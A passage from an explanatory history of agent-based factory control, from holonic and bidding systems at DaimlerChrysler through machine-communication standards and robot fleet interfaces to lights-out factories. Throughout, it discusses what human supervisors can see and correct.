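Other researchers removed the hierarchy altogether and had machine controllers coordinate directly with each other. Such a plant handles breakdowns well, but if each controller acts only on its own goals, overall production suffers. Holonic manufacturing was an attempt to keep some hierarchy and make it flexible. The writer Arthur Koestler had coined the word "holon" for something that is complete in itself and also part of a larger whole, as a workcell is within a factory.

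*Reference architecture for holonic manufacturing systems* (Van Brussel, Wyns and colleagues, 1998) proposed a general plan for these systems, called PROSA after its product, resource, order and staff units. A resource unit consists of a machine and the software that controls it. A product unit stores the operations a product needs and the settings for each. An order unit manages one job and finds the resources for it. For the gear housing, the order unit would get the possible next operations from the product unit, check when the mills could do them, and reserve a time on one.

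Staff units are optional and only give advice. Van Brussel and Valckenaers (2017), in *Design of Holonic Manufacturing Systems*, write that the advice may come from a central scheduling program or from a person, but that the other units make the final decision. An order unit follows the schedule it receives unless the schedule has become unworkable or the unit finds a significantly better solution.

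This reverses the usual arrangement, in which software recommends and a person decides. The division of duties suggests that a planner whose wishes reached the machines only through a staff unit would have less power than a foreman with two minutes to cancel a rerouting, though a real plant could give the planner a separate override. Bussmann notes that the wider holonic concept includes an interface to people in each unit. The concept also counts human workers as holons, and PROSA lists personnel among the resources.

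The first PROSA systems were short-sighted. Van Brussel and Valckenaers compare them to cars on a road, each finding its own way with no overall coordination. They use a heat-treatment plant to show the benefit of coordination. A full furnace costs almost the same to run as a partly filled one, so parts that need compatible temperatures should go in together. This will not happen if each order takes the first free furnace.

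The remedy imitates the scent trails of ants. Each order unit regularly sends small programs through a software model of the plant to try out routes, and the machines reply with the times they could do the work. The order unit then picks a route and reserves time on the machines along it. Reservations expire unless the order unit renews them, as a scent fades, so those for a cancelled job soon disappear. Together, the remaining reservations form a schedule for the near future that keeps changing. A supervisor can inspect this schedule before the work happens, which simple bidding does not allow.

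### Production 2000+

DaimlerChrysler introduced bidding in a car plant with Production 2000+, a system for machining engine parts in large numbers. The company led the consortium that developed the system, and *Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control* (Bussmann and Schild, 2000) explains how it worked. Computer-controlled machine tools stood in a row, and at least two could do any given step. One conveyor carried workpieces forward past the machines, another carried them back, and a third fed them into the machines. A workpiece that could not get into its machine could circle until there was room.

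Every workpiece, machine and switch had its own software agent. The workpiece agent tracked which operations were done and which remained, and held an auction for the next ones. The machine agent controlled how much work the machine took on. The switch agent sent each workpiece towards its machine by the most direct route, or by another if that route was full. Each detour raised the workpiece's priority by one, and switches served the highest priority first, so no workpiece would circle forever.

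The machine agent relied on a count called the virtual buffer:

P = P_in + P_out

P_in is the number of workpieces that have chosen the machine and are waiting to be processed. P_out is the number that the machine has finished but that have not yet found a next machine. A machine has room for another workpiece only if P is below the machine's upper limit, P_max. Engineers were to set P_max no higher than the number of workpieces that would fit on the stretch of conveyor at that machine.

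An auction began when a workpiece entered the system or left a machine. The workpiece's agent announced the operations due, in order. A machine's agent bid if its machine had room and could do the first operation. Each bid included P and how many of the operations the machine could do in a row. The workpiece's agent chose the bid with the lowest P and used the number of operations only to break ties.

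A machine that had just broken down could still bid. Bussmann and Schild reasoned that the auction allocated future work, and that a short stoppage was a poor guide to the machine's state when the workpiece arrived. They also saw no need to guard against dishonest bids, because one company designed all the agents. A bid could still be wrong, for instance if the agent had miscounted.

### How a blockage reaches the loading station

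Suppose machines 1, 2 and 3 each have a limit of 4, and their virtual buffers hold 3, 1 and 4 cylinder heads. The next cylinder head needs drilling and then reaming, which finishes the hole to its exact size. Machines 1 and 3 can do both, but machine 2 can only drill, so its parts go on to a separate reaming machine. Machine 2 still wins the auction because a shorter buffer takes priority over an extra operation.

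The reaming machine, however, has broken down. It kept winning parts until its queue filled up at four, so the parts that machine 2 drills have nowhere to go. The table shows the next few arrivals, assuming machines 1 and 3 finish nothing in the meantime.

| Event | Machine 1 | Machine 2 (in + out) | Machine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the auction | 3 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 4 |
| The first cylinder head chooses machine 2 | 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 4 |
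| Machine 2 drills both parts but cannot pass them on | 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 4 |
| The second chooses machine 2, which still has the lowest count | 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 4 |
| The third finds a tie and chooses machine 1, which offers two operations | 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 4 |
| The fourth chooses machine 2, the only one with room | 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 |

Machine 2's count falls only when a part finds its next machine, not when the part is drilled. Machine 2 therefore keeps winning work for a while after its exit is blocked, but it can never have more than four parts.

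No machine has room for the fifth cylinder head, so it keeps repeating its auction. Until a machine accepts it, it counts towards the P_out of the milling machine it has just left, near the start of the line. More parts join it there until the milling machine reaches its own limit. No machine then accepts new castings at the loading station, and the loader stops feeding them in.

Production continues at a lower rate. Whenever machine 1 or 3 passes on a part, a place opens, a part moves up from the milling machine, and the loader can release a casting. If each of the three machines had been passing on ten parts an hour, the loader slows from thirty castings an hour to twenty, although no program calculates the new rate or sends it to the loader.

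Without these limits, the parts would still back up, but only once the conveyors were full. Bussmann and Schild wanted to keep the conveyors from filling because a jam takes a long time to clear, and output can stay low well after someone has repaired the original fault.

### Overflow warnings and the proof against deadlock

Limits can also bring a system to a standstill. Suppose parts normally go from machine A to machine B, but some have to go back from B to A. If both machines have reached their limit of 4 and each holds finished parts that can go only to the other, neither can release a part, and both stay blocked.

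In the complete version of Production 2000+, a full machine therefore still bid for work it could do, but its bid carried an overflow warning. A workpiece could accept such a bid only if no machine further forward could do the operation and every other bid also carried a warning. It then made an "enforcement award", which the machine had to accept.

In the example, the part at B has to go back, so it makes an enforcement award to A. The counts at A and B change from 4 and 4 to 5 and 3, which briefly puts A over its limit but keeps the total at 8. B now has room, so the part waiting at A moves forward and the counts return to 4 and 4.

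Bussmann and Schild proved that this always works. In a deadlock, machines block each other in a circle. Under the new rule, a full machine can block a part only if the part must move forward to reach it, since a part moving backward can force its way in. A circle of blocked machines would therefore need a circle of forward moves. But the designers define the forward direction so that forward moves cannot form a circle, which rules out deadlock.

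They also proved that if parts can enter each loop of machines at only one point, enforcement awards never push the total number of workpieces above the sum of the machines' limits. An enforcement award moves a part from one machine in the loop to another without changing the total. With a second entrance, a new part could take the vacated place before the loop had settled.

Both proofs cover only the rules, so a snapped conveyor or an agent that reports the wrong count can still stop the line. The basic auction also does not guarantee that every workpiece eventually gets a machine, so one part could keep losing to others while the line as a whole runs well. Bussmann and Schild suggested giving each workpiece a budget or keeping a waiting queue at each machine. Only the budgets would require a central board.

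### Results and the missing second system

DaimlerChrysler first tested the design in simulations, using product types, machining times and breakdown patterns from its own plants. In a typical run, 36 machines worked for 63 hours and produced an average of 70.54 workpieces an hour, about 99.7% of the theoretical maximum of 70.73. Existing production lines reached at most 75% of their theoretical maximum.

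This comparison probably overstates the benefit of bidding. It compares a simulation with real lines, and Production 2000+ also had interchangeable machines and conveyors that let parts bypass a breakdown. A good central scheduler with the same equipment might have come close to the same figure.

In 1999 DaimlerChrysler installed a system of six machines at its engine plant in Stuttgart-Untertürkheim, as a bypass to an existing cylinder head line. Schneider Electric built the control software. Throughput in tests was nearly what the simulation had predicted. DaimlerChrysler then added two more machines and an automatic loader and used the system for series production of cylinder heads for a four-cylinder Mercedes diesel engine. It ran for five years, until that cylinder head went out of production. Few agent systems of the time had a record like this, although it had only eight machines,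 compared with 36 in the simulation.

DaimlerChrysler never built a second Production 2000+ system, and the developers gave economic reasons for this. The system's main advantage was that it could switch to almost any product, but the company had to pay for this flexibility immediately and might never need it. In practice, a line rarely made more than two or three major variants at once. Gantry loaders, which lift parts in and out of machines from an overhead beam, gave similar productivity gains without such an expensive transport system. Nearly all the machining systems that the company installed afterwards used gantry loaders.

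The bidding had worked, so the lack of a successor is weak evidence against it as a method of control. The developers also thought that the calculation might have a different result in other industries. Bussmann adds that agent systems remained rare partly because agents can produce many kinds of overall behaviour, and a careless designer may get one that nobody intended.

### ProVis.Agent and the Bremen control room

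DaimlerChrysler's plant in Bremen used agents to collect information for people in a control room, not to bid for jobs. In 2005 it ordered a new monitoring and control system for the next Mercedes C-class from a Fraunhofer research institute in Karlsruhe. Jacke, Sauer and Sutschet's *ProVis.Agent* describes a set of agents that each handled one function, such as reading signals from the PLCs, supplying the operators' screens or storing data. The agents exchanged messages under an existing standard for agent software. About 150 PLCs in each shop fed the system, which had to process several hundred signals a second at busy moments such as a shift change.

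According to Sauer's *Production monitoring and control*, older monitoring systems could show staff how many cars a breakdown affected, but not which customers' orders those cars belonged to. The new system could be connected to the software that held the order data. Fraunhofer also built a simulation that used the current breakdowns and the stock of parts between stations to calculate output for the next three to five shifts. Staff could then adjust the line speed and the number of workers.

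In Manufacturing Management's *Agent-based system drives Mercedes C Class production*, Sauer says that once the system was in use, it also suggested what the person in the control room needed to do to meet the output target. That could mean postponing a break, moving workers to other places on the line or changing the order of the cars.

This seems to put the person in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, because the break stays where it is until someone moves it. Jacke and colleagues wanted operators always to be able to judge the consequences of their actions. They also expected users to get lost among the connected systems' functions unless software picked out the relevant ones. These were the developers' aims, and they gave no measurements of how well operators judged the advice or how often operators rejected it.

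There are two reasons to want such measurements. The simulation only analyses the situation, while the suggestions choose an action, and the pooled experiments on automation found that operators' performance after a breakdown was most likely to suffer when automation took that step. The suggestions also served an output target, so a controller who rejected one might have had to explain a shortfall.

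### What a supervisor could see

Published accounts of Production 2000+ describe the machines in detail but include very little about the people who worked with them, so what a supervisor could see or do must largely be inferred from the system's rules.

A central schedule lets a supervisor compare what was planned with what happened. If a machine should have finished a batch at 10:15 and has not, something is wrong there. Production 2000+ had no such schedule because it assigned each workpiece at the last possible moment. Bussmann and Schild argued that constant changes would have made a schedule useless anyway. That is a good reason not to run the machines from a schedule, but without one the supervisor has no standard for judging whether a particular machine is behind.

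A slowdown can also appear far from its cause. In the cylinder-head example, a supervisor at the loading station sees castings waiting and an idle loader. The fault is in the reaming machine, three machines away from the loader. The milling machine and machine 2 are in good order, and everything between the loader and the reaming machine is working as designed.

The virtual buffer's two components, parts waiting (P_in) and parts finished (P_out), would help to find the blockage. The broken reaming machine has four parts waiting and none finished, or 4 + 0. Machine 2 soon drills everything it has and stands at 0 + 4. A high P_out means the trouble lies further along, and a high P_in that does not fall points to the machine itself. The total is four in both cases, so it would not tell a supervisor which machine had failed. A screen that showed both numbers for every machine would let the supervisor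 trace the blockage in a minute or so.

The simple, fixed rules also help. The agents choose only within rules that an engineer has written, so they have much less autonomy than the language models that came later. Anyone with a record of all the bids can work out which machine should have won, but only afterwards, because the next auctions begin before anyone could check the last one. Ideally, the record includes Smith's "busy" and "ineligible" replies. Without them, a machine that never bids because someone entered its abilities wrongly will look idle.

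With the proof, an engineer can rule out deadlocks caused by the bidding rules in advance, so the night shift doesn't need to watch for them. But the proof assumes a layout in which the forward direction contains no circles and each loop has a single entrance. If the plant adds a machine or a new route, somebody has to check both conditions again. This is a form of what Baum and Laux call anticipatory control, and it depends on the person who changes the layout knowing about the conditions.

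The rules suggest that a suspect machine could easily be taken out of service by deleting its operations from the list of what it can do. It would then stop bidding, and new work would go to other machines. Lowering its limit to zero would be less reliable, because the machine would still bid with a warning and might receive an enforcement award. There is no record of whether supervisors at Untertürkheim could make either change themselves or had to call an engineer.

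Holomobiles, another agent system that Bussmann describes, was designed so that engine assembly could continue if the agents failed. The agents controlled only extra equipment, such as additional workstations, engine storage and the driverless vehicles that served them. When a blockage built up, an agent at a docking station could take an engine off the main line and send it to an additional workstation or to storage. The main line had conventional controls and could run without agents, so a supervisor who distrusted them could have switched them off and lost only the extra capacity. The developers tested the design in simulation.

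At Bremen, the control-room staff saw far more of the overall situation, including the forecast for the next shifts. But they had to trust a calculation that combined many signals, and checking it would have been harder than checking which of three bids was lowest. A plant could combine the two approaches by letting machines bid for work while a separate program forecasts the results for a supervisor. The later PROSA systems, with their constantly updated agendas, came close to this, though their forecasts were primarily for the order units and machines.

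By 2008 some designers had begun to include the operator's view from the start. Dannegger and Greenwood's *Autonomic Machine Control* describes a machine for soldering circuit boards, built from modules such as heaters and a cooler, each with its own agent. An agent communicated directly only with the modules on either side. When a board was ready to move on, the sending module stopped and signaled the next one, which set its conveyor speed and then gave permission to send. The operator's screen adapted to the modules installed, with simple controls for operators and more detailed ones for technicians, and engineers could set up logs of each process step to help trace errors. Each heater also had to keep its temperature within limits even if a lid was opened. This control was good for the solder, but it could also hide a growing fault in the heater, as Bainbridge had warned.

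## Common languages for machines and mobile robot fleets, 2008 to 2026

One company designed all the agents in Production 2000+, so workpieces and machines used the same messages with the same meanings. Most factories, however, buy equipment from many makers. One maker's drill may store its spindle temperature as 615 in a memory location that only the manual explains, while another's stores it as 61.5 under a different name. An engineer had to write a translation for each machine, and another whenever the plant bought a new one. Since about 2008, factories have increasingly replaced these translations with common formats for reading a machine's data, delivering messages, describing what a machine can do, bidding for jobs and directing mobile robots.

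### OPC UA and MQTT

OPC UA (Unified Architecture), which the OPC Foundation released in 2008, defines how a machine presents its data and functions to other software. The machine presents them as a tree of objects that other programs can browse. A drill's tree might include a spindle, and under it a temperature. Every value has a data type, a timestamp and a status code that marks it as good, uncertain or bad, so a program that reads the temperature also gets the time of the measurement and a warning if the sensor has failed.

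The tree can also contain methods, which are functions that other software can call. A program might call "drill hole" with a diameter and a depth, and the drill then makes the hole and returns a result. Language-model agents later operated machines by calling such methods. Data types catch some mistakes, such as a word where the depth should be, but not differences in meaning, such as when one maker measures depth from the surface of the part and another from the machine table. Industry groups therefore publish additional specifications that standardize the names and meanings for one kind of machine, such as robots or machine tools.

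MQTT is a protocol for delivering messages. A machine publishes each message under a topic, such as "drill 4/state", and sends it to a central program called a broker. The broker forwards it to every program that has subscribed to the topic. The drill doesn't need a list of subscribers, so a plant can add a screen for the foreman without changing the drill. A logging program can likewise subscribe to all the offers in a negotiation, including the losing ones, which a foreman needs to explain a decision. MQTT does not specify what the messages contain, so machines that use it also need a shared definition of the contents.

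### Two drills bid for a job

The Asset Administration Shell is a standard digital description of a machine, a product or anything else of value in a plant. In *Analysis of Asset Administration Shell-based Negotiation Processes for Scaling Applications*, Dietrich, Lechler and Verl (2026) describe it as a structured collection of data about the asset's whole life, with a single point of access. The simplest shell is a file. A "proactive" shell also has software that can contact other shells and negotiate with them.

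Two German engineering associations, VDI and VDE, wrote the rules for negotiating. Part 1 of their guideline 2193 defines the structure and types of messages. Part 2, *Language for I4.0 components* (2020), adds a bidding procedure based on Smith's contract net. "I4.0" is short for Industry 4.0, a German name for networked manufacturing.

Dietrich, Ellwein and colleagues built a prototype that follows the guideline and described it in *Decentralized Multi-Stage Service Negotiation in Value Networks with Proactive AAS* (2026). The example below uses invented machines and prices to show how its sequence of messages would work for a gear housing that needs an 8-millimetre hole.

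The housing's software first checks that milling, which must come before drilling, is complete. It then sends the drilling machines a call for proposals with the hole's diameter, its depth and a deadline of five seconds. It does not reveal its spending limit of €1.50. Drill A compares the request with its abilities and workload, reserves time for the job and offers to do it for €1.20. Drill B does the same and offers €0.90. After the deadline, the housing's software discards any offer that is late or too expensive, orders the hole from drill B and sends a rejection to drill A, which releases its reserved time. Drill B confirms the order, drills the hole and returns the result. The housing's software can then request the next operation.

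If both drills had been fully booked, each would have sent a refusal, much like Smith's "busy" reply, and the housing's software would have tried again later. A foreman can also read the refusals in the log.

The log is limited because the prototype's messages include only public properties, while private ones stay with the machine's owner. A drilling company can publish its price and keep its production cost private. The foreman can see that drill B won by 30 cents but may not be able to find out why drill A's price was higher. The owner of a single plant can open all the records, but the secrecy between companies is deliberate.

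Offers are also binding, and VDI/VDE says it aims to set up legally binding chains of work across companies. A foreman who manually reassigns a job that has gone to another company may break a contract, so the foreman's authority to intervene depends on what the companies agreed before the bidding began.

### Bidding with hundreds of machines

Most tests of proactive shells have involved only a few of them. Dietrich, Lechler and Verl simulated up to 256 machines and 512 products, always with twice as many products as machines. Each product needed one job of about 20 seconds. With one machine and two products, a run took about 22 seconds on average, partly because many products found no suitable machine. The largest systems took up to 360 seconds. Since each machine had only two jobs on average, about 30 seconds should have been enough.

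The delay came largely from how products chose offers and how machines handled calls. Every product took the cheapest offer, so products with small budgets had to wait for the cheap machines. Each machine answered calls in the order they arrived, and after making a binding offer it had to wait until the product replied or the deadline passed. A product called for proposals about once in small systems but about four times in a system with 128 machines, where each call brought many answers. Starting hundreds of programs on one server took up to 90 seconds, which explains part of the slowdown but not the trend.

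With 128 machines and 256 products, four calls for proposals per product add up to about a thousand in a few minutes, too many for anyone to follow one by one. A foreman could still watch totals, such as the number of products on their third or fourth attempt, and that number would have revealed the problem in this simulation.

In the later prototype by Dietrich, Ellwein and colleagues, a machine collects the calls that arrive within its response time and answers those that best match the quality it provides, rather than answering the first call. In a test with four simulated companies and five configurable pocket tools, the whole run took 487.7 seconds, 11% less than the 547.8 seconds under the first-come rule. Timers stood in for the physical work. The saving is encouraging, but four companies are too few to show that the change would prevent the slowdown among hundreds of machines.

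### How a fleet controller directs robots of different makes

Mobile robots that share aisles need coordination to keep them out of each other's way, and VDA 5050 is an interface for doing this centrally. VDA, the German car industry association, develops it with the mechanical engineering association VDMA. *An Industrial Perspective on Multi-Agent Decision Making for Interoperable Robot Navigation* (2023) explains that the interface assumes one controller for all the vehicles in a plant. A company can then mix vehicles from several makers, or replace the controller and keep the vehicles. The robots do not negotiate with each other, and no person relays or approves their movements.

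The current version, 3.0.0, appeared in March 2026 as VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026). The controller and the robots exchange messages over MQTT. An order lists the points a robot should pass and the stretches between them, and the controller divides this route into two parts. The robot may drive the first part, the base, and must stop at its end unless the controller has extended it. The second part, the horizon, shows where the controller currently plans to send the robot next.

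Suppose a cart has to carry the gear housing from point A to point F while another vehicle is unloading at D. The controller sends the whole route but releases it only as far as C. If the other vehicle leaves in time, the controller releases D and E, and the cart drives on without braking. If not, the cart waits at C. The controller can also replace D, E and F with a different route, because it has not released them yet.

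The controller cannot change the stretch from A to C in this way, because wireless messages can get lost and it has to assume that the robot has already driven any stretch it has released. It can cancel the whole order, but VDA considers even that unreliable for the same reason. A robot that loses its connection keeps going to the end of its base. A cancel button on a supervisor's screen therefore cannot replace an emergency stop, and VDA says explicitly that the interface is not a safety standard.

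A short base gives the controller more chances to change the route and limits how far a cart can go without contact. It also makes the cart depend on prompt messages. In *Teleoperating Mobile Robots via VDA 5050*, an April 2026 conference paper, Wagner, Toenning and colleagues note that a delay of around 50 milliseconds in extending the route can make a robot brake.

Robots report their remaining route, load, battery and errors whenever something relevant changes, and at least every 30 seconds. The supervisor sees this information only through the controller's software, so how the software presents it matters. Displaying the horizon could be especially useful because it shows a planned movement before the robot has permission to make it.

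### Blocked routes and manual control

If a pallet falls between B and C, the cart may be able to steer around it. The controller can allow this by defining a corridor with left and right boundaries along a stretch of the route, and it can require the cart to request permission before leaving its normal path. If the cart cannot get past, it reports that C is unreachable and waits for instructions from the controller. It must not try again by itself. VDA leaves the choice of response, like the rest of traffic management, to the maker of the controller. The controller might cancel the order and send the cart down another aisle, or it might call a person.

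VDA sorts errors into four levels according to what the robot can still do.

| Level | Example | Can it continue its order? | Can it take a new order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Dirty scanner | Yes | Yes |
| Urgent | Low battery | Yes | Yes |
| Critical | The object to be picked up is missing | No | Yes |
| Fatal | The robot no longer knows where it is | No | No, a person has to intervene |

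If a fallen pallet makes a point unreachable, the error counts as critical, which does not necessarily require a person to step in. Robots can attach an explanation and a suggested remedy to an error, in several languages. This helps meet the requirement that operators understand warnings, if the robot's maker has written useful text.

A person can also take control of a robot. Depending on the mode, the robot either keeps its order and continues once the person hands back control, or deletes the order and needs a new one from the controller. VDA 5050 has no built-in function for driving a robot remotely with a camera, so plants that want this usually add a separate system for each make of robot. Wagner and colleagues propose an extension that lets a person steer a stuck robot using video from it. The extension reserves space for the robot so that other vehicles keep clear. They evaluated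 it in simulation.

Version 3.0 gives robots more freedom. The announcement (VDA, 2026) describes zones in which robots plan their own paths between the points in an order and share those paths with the controller. In some zones, a robot must propose one or more paths and wait for the controller to approve one. If no answer arrives, it must stay out of the zone. This is closer to joint decision-making than a fixed route is, although the controller still makes the final choice.

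Several manufacturers support the interface. Futrell (2026), in *OTTO Expands VDA 5050 Support for Mixed Fleet Control*, reports that Rockwell Automation's OTTO robots are now certified with compatible software from Idealworks, NAiSE and SYNAOS. In *What is the VDA 5050?*, IFL, the Karlsruhe institute that leads the technical development, lists a customer reference from Volkswagen's commercial vehicle division and a site with two fleets. These examples show that the interface is in commercial use but not how common it is, and most come from sources with an interest in its success. Kollmorgen, which supplies vehicle controls, acknowledges that connecting different types of vehicle can still be technically complex.

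### Self-organising logistics at KTH

Researchers at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, want to give more of these decisions to the machines and people doing the work. *Toward Self-Organizing Production Logistics* (Klein, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-layer design. The physical layer contains robots, conveyors, storage and people. In the decision layer, each physical resource has an agent that can accept tasks, report changes and negotiate. Other agents have no physical counterpart and do jobs such as running simulations. The knowledge layer stores shared definitions of products and tasks, along with safety requirements and rules for when to escalate a problem.

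The researchers plan a first demonstration in a laboratory, where an assembly station orders a kit of parts. A person picks the parts from storage, a mobile robot transports them, and a robot arm assembles the kit in a box. A second person handles the boxes at the kitting station, and a third receives and confirms the finished kit. The researchers intend to cause three disturbances: the mobile robot stops on the way, an urgent order arrives, and someone picks the wrong part. They want to see how agents based on language models respond, how people can take part in the recovery, and whether a supervisor agent with an overview of the whole task improves the decisions.

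The researchers have published the design and the plan but no test results, so there is no evidence yet that the system recovers faster than a central controller would. They rated how much each design feature should contribute to each goal, and "human governance" got the highest rating for protecting basic performance and the lowest for responsiveness. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, but they reflect a real conflict, because each decision that waits for a person slows the response.

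People also have a narrower role in the demonstration than the word "governance" suggests. All three have tasks within the process, and the supervisor is software. Klein and colleagues value people for interpreting unclear situations and handling exceptions. The person at the kitting station might do this by noticing a wrong part, but sees only that station. Unless the experiment also gives someone the supervisor agent's overview, it will show how well people help the agents recover but reveal much less about whether a person could tell that the agents had chosen badly.

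### How many robots one person can supervise

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced a simple estimate called fan-out for the number of robots that one person can handle. It uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working again. (Olsen and Goodrich call the second quantity interaction effort, because much of it is thinking and hard to time.) Each robot takes up the following share of a supervisor's time:

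interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

Fan-out is 1 divided by this share, which simplifies to:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot runs for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, it takes up 2 minutes of the supervisor's time in every 22. The fan-out, which is the number of robots one person can supervise, is therefore 20 / 2 + 1 = 11. The supervisor helps each robot in turn. After the eleventh, 22 minutes have passed and the first robot has just stopped again. At any moment, ten robots are working and one is getting help.

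The supervisor in this calculation never has a free minute, so 11 is a maximum and a poor target for staffing. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used the same idea in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* to study how an operator can use the time when a robot doesn't need attention, either to manage other robots or to do different work.

Neglect time was difficult to measure. In *Fan-out*, a 2004 conference paper, Olsen and Wood describe placing a simulated robot at random in a landscape of trees and rocks and timing how long it made progress. The resulting times were much too long, because real users redirected the robot early when they saw trouble coming and often did not trust it to solve small problems. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to measuring how long a robot was active between commands.

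They also divided interaction time into choosing which robot to help, remembering what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. The first two steps take longer as the number of robots grows. If this raises interaction time from 2 minutes to 3, the estimate drops from 11 robots to fewer than 8. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) criticised the formula for assuming ideal conditions, in which the operator moves from robot to robot and no false alarms take up time.

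### Six robots behind one blocked aisle

The formula also assumes that the robots stop one after another. If a pallet blocks an aisle and six of the eleven robots stop at once, the supervisor needs 2 minutes for each. The first gets help immediately, the second after 2 minutes, and the sixth after 10. Together they spend 30 minutes waiting, on top of 12 minutes getting help. If they had stopped at different times, as in the rotation above, none would have waited.

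The other five robots keep working, but each still needs help after about 20 minutes. Two or three will probably stop before the sixth is moving again, and they have to wait too.

Later research on people who supervise several uncrewed aircraft corrected the formula by adding waiting time to interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The six robots wait 5 minutes on average, which gives 20 / (2 + 5) + 1, or just under 4 robots per supervisor. The true figure would be that low only if every stop involved a group of six. Still, a plant that follows the simple formula and assigns one supervisor to eleven robots will be badly understaffed whenever an aisle is blocked.

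Olsen and Goodrich knew that robots in a crowded space get in each other's way. They set this aside as a limit of the task because they wanted to compare user interfaces. That was reasonable for their purpose, but crowding is a main reason robots stop in factory aisles.

Coordination makes simultaneous stops more likely because the machines come to depend on the same systems. A fleet may share one map, one controller and one wireless network. If the broker fails, every cart drives to the end of its base and stops. Coordination can also move a problem elsewhere. A controller that sends ten carts around a blocked aisle may fill the next one, much as blockages spread along the line in Production 2000+. An average stop rate from a month of normal running is a poor guide to days when many carts stop at once or a blockage spreads.

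The same coordination can make the recovery much faster. The supervisor needs to take only one action instead of six if marking the aisle as closed makes the controller cancel the six carts' orders and send new ones. For this to work, the screen has to show one blocked aisle with six carts behind it, because a supervisor who sees six separate errors would naturally deal with them in turn. This will not always be enough, since carts standing nose to tail in a narrow aisle may have no room to turn, and somebody may have to drive them out one at a time. A plant can estimate its staffing better by considering how many robots one likely fault could stop and how long the last of them could safely wait.

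### Displays that show the wrong state

VDA 5050 does not guarantee delivery of status messages, and a robot with nothing new to report may wait up to 30 seconds between them. If the message about a stop gets lost, the supervisor's screen may keep showing the robot as moving until the next report arrives, which could delay help. Displaying the age of each report would at least show the supervisor which positions to doubt. If the connection breaks, the broker sends out a message that the robot left with it for this purpose.

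Readings can be falsified deliberately as well as lost by accident. In the Stuxnet case, which became public in 2010, malicious software damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while the operators saw falsified readings that looked normal. Their displays gave them no reason to use whatever training, authority and means they had to stop the machines.

Even with a common language, a compromised machine can still send false values. OPC UA can encrypt and sign messages, which protects them as they travel between programs, but a correctly signed message can contain a value that was false when it was sent. VDA 5050 leaves security to whoever sets up the message broker. When machines collaborate, a false value can misdirect other machines as well as mislead the operator. If a mill wrongly reports an empty queue, machines throughout the hall will send it work, even though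 they are functioning correctly.

The operator needs some evidence that does not pass through the same software. This could come from directly wired instruments for the main readings, as Bainbridge suggested, a separate vibration sensor, or a count of finished parts at the exit. In a hall full of mobile robots, the simplest check is for someone to walk down the aisle and look, which is possible only if the plant still has people on the floor.

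## Factories with few people on the floor, 1980s to 2026

Unattended production means running a factory, or part of one, with no staff on the floor for a shift or longer. People also call it lights-out or dark-factory production, because robots can work without lighting. In the early 1980s, General Motors and the Japanese robot maker FANUC set out to build factories that needed very few people. FANUC came much closer, partly because it made a much simpler range of products.

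### General Motors and FANUC

Roger Smith, who chaired General Motors from 1981 to 1990, hoped automation would help the company catch up with Japanese carmakers. His showpiece was the Detroit-Hamtramck assembly plant, which opened in 1985 with about 260 robots and a fleet of driverless carts. Journalists reported that paint robots sprayed each other instead of the cars, that other robots smashed windscreens, and that carts stood still while technicians looked for the software fault. These stories have grown famous through retelling, and there is no published count of how often these failures occurred. But the plant did run well below its planned rate in its first year.

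A paint robot of that period followed a stored path once it received a signal that a certain car model was in position. If the signal was wrong, or the car was missing or out of place, the robot sprayed anyway, whereas a human painter would have noticed the problem.

In 1984 General Motors reopened a factory in Fremont, California, as a joint venture with Toyota, using Toyota's production methods and far less automation than at Hamtramck. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) put assembly work at Fremont at 19 hours per car, against 31 at a conventional General Motors plant in Massachusetts. The book did not compare Fremont with Hamtramck, so its figures show how much a company could gain without many robots, but not how much General Motors lost by using them.

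General Motors' Manufacturing Automation Protocol (MAP), first released in 1982, was meant to connect all the company's programmable factory devices on one network. The company had some 40,000 of these devices, and by its own count only about 15% could communicate beyond their own part of the process. Under MAP, devices took turns by passing a "token", and only the device that held the token could send. If 30 devices each keep the token for at most 5 milliseconds, none waits much longer than 150 milliseconds, which is useful when a late message can stop a line.

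MAP equipment was expensive, and later versions did not work well with earlier ones. Most factories chose Ethernet, which was cheaper. Even if MAP had succeeded, it would only have let machines exchange data, not collaborate.

Reports from the early 1980s describe machining at FANUC's Fuji plant continuing through the night with one person in the control room. By 2003, FANUC vice president Gary Zywiol was describing a factory where robots built about 50 robots every 24 hours and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. The company also turned off the heating and air conditioning there.

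These are the company's own figures, but they are plausible. FANUC makes robots, machine tools and the controllers for both, so it could design the machines and the product to suit each other, and it didn't have to fit carpets, wiring and seats into a moving car body. A Philips factory in the Netherlands that makes electric razors, another small and repetitive product, used 128 robots and still kept nine people to check quality at the end of the process.

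### Tesla's Model 3 line

Tesla took over the Fremont factory in 2010 and later tried to automate much of its Model 3 assembly there. It had planned to make 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017, but at the end of March 2018 it was making about 2,000. Elon Musk, the chief executive, said in a television interview that Tesla had built a complex network of conveyors to carry parts, found that it did not work, and removed it. On 13 April 2018 he wrote on Twitter that excessive automation had been his mistake and that humans were "underrated".

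One robot at Tesla was meant to place fibreglass mats on top of battery packs, but it often failed to pick up the soft material, which people can pick up easily. Engineers put a lot of effort into automating this step before Tesla tested cars without the mats, found no difference, and dropped the step.

In June 2018 Tesla added another assembly line in a large tent outside the factory, with simpler equipment and more manual work. In the last week of that month the company made 5,031 Model 3s, about a fifth of them in the tent. These accounts also come from Tesla, but they deserve more trust than a claim of success would, because a company has little reason to invent its own failure. Tesla kept many of its robots, especially for welding bodies. It brought people back mainly for final assembly, where parts are soft or flexible and arrive in slightly different positions.

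### Xiaomi and the Chinese plants reported in 2026

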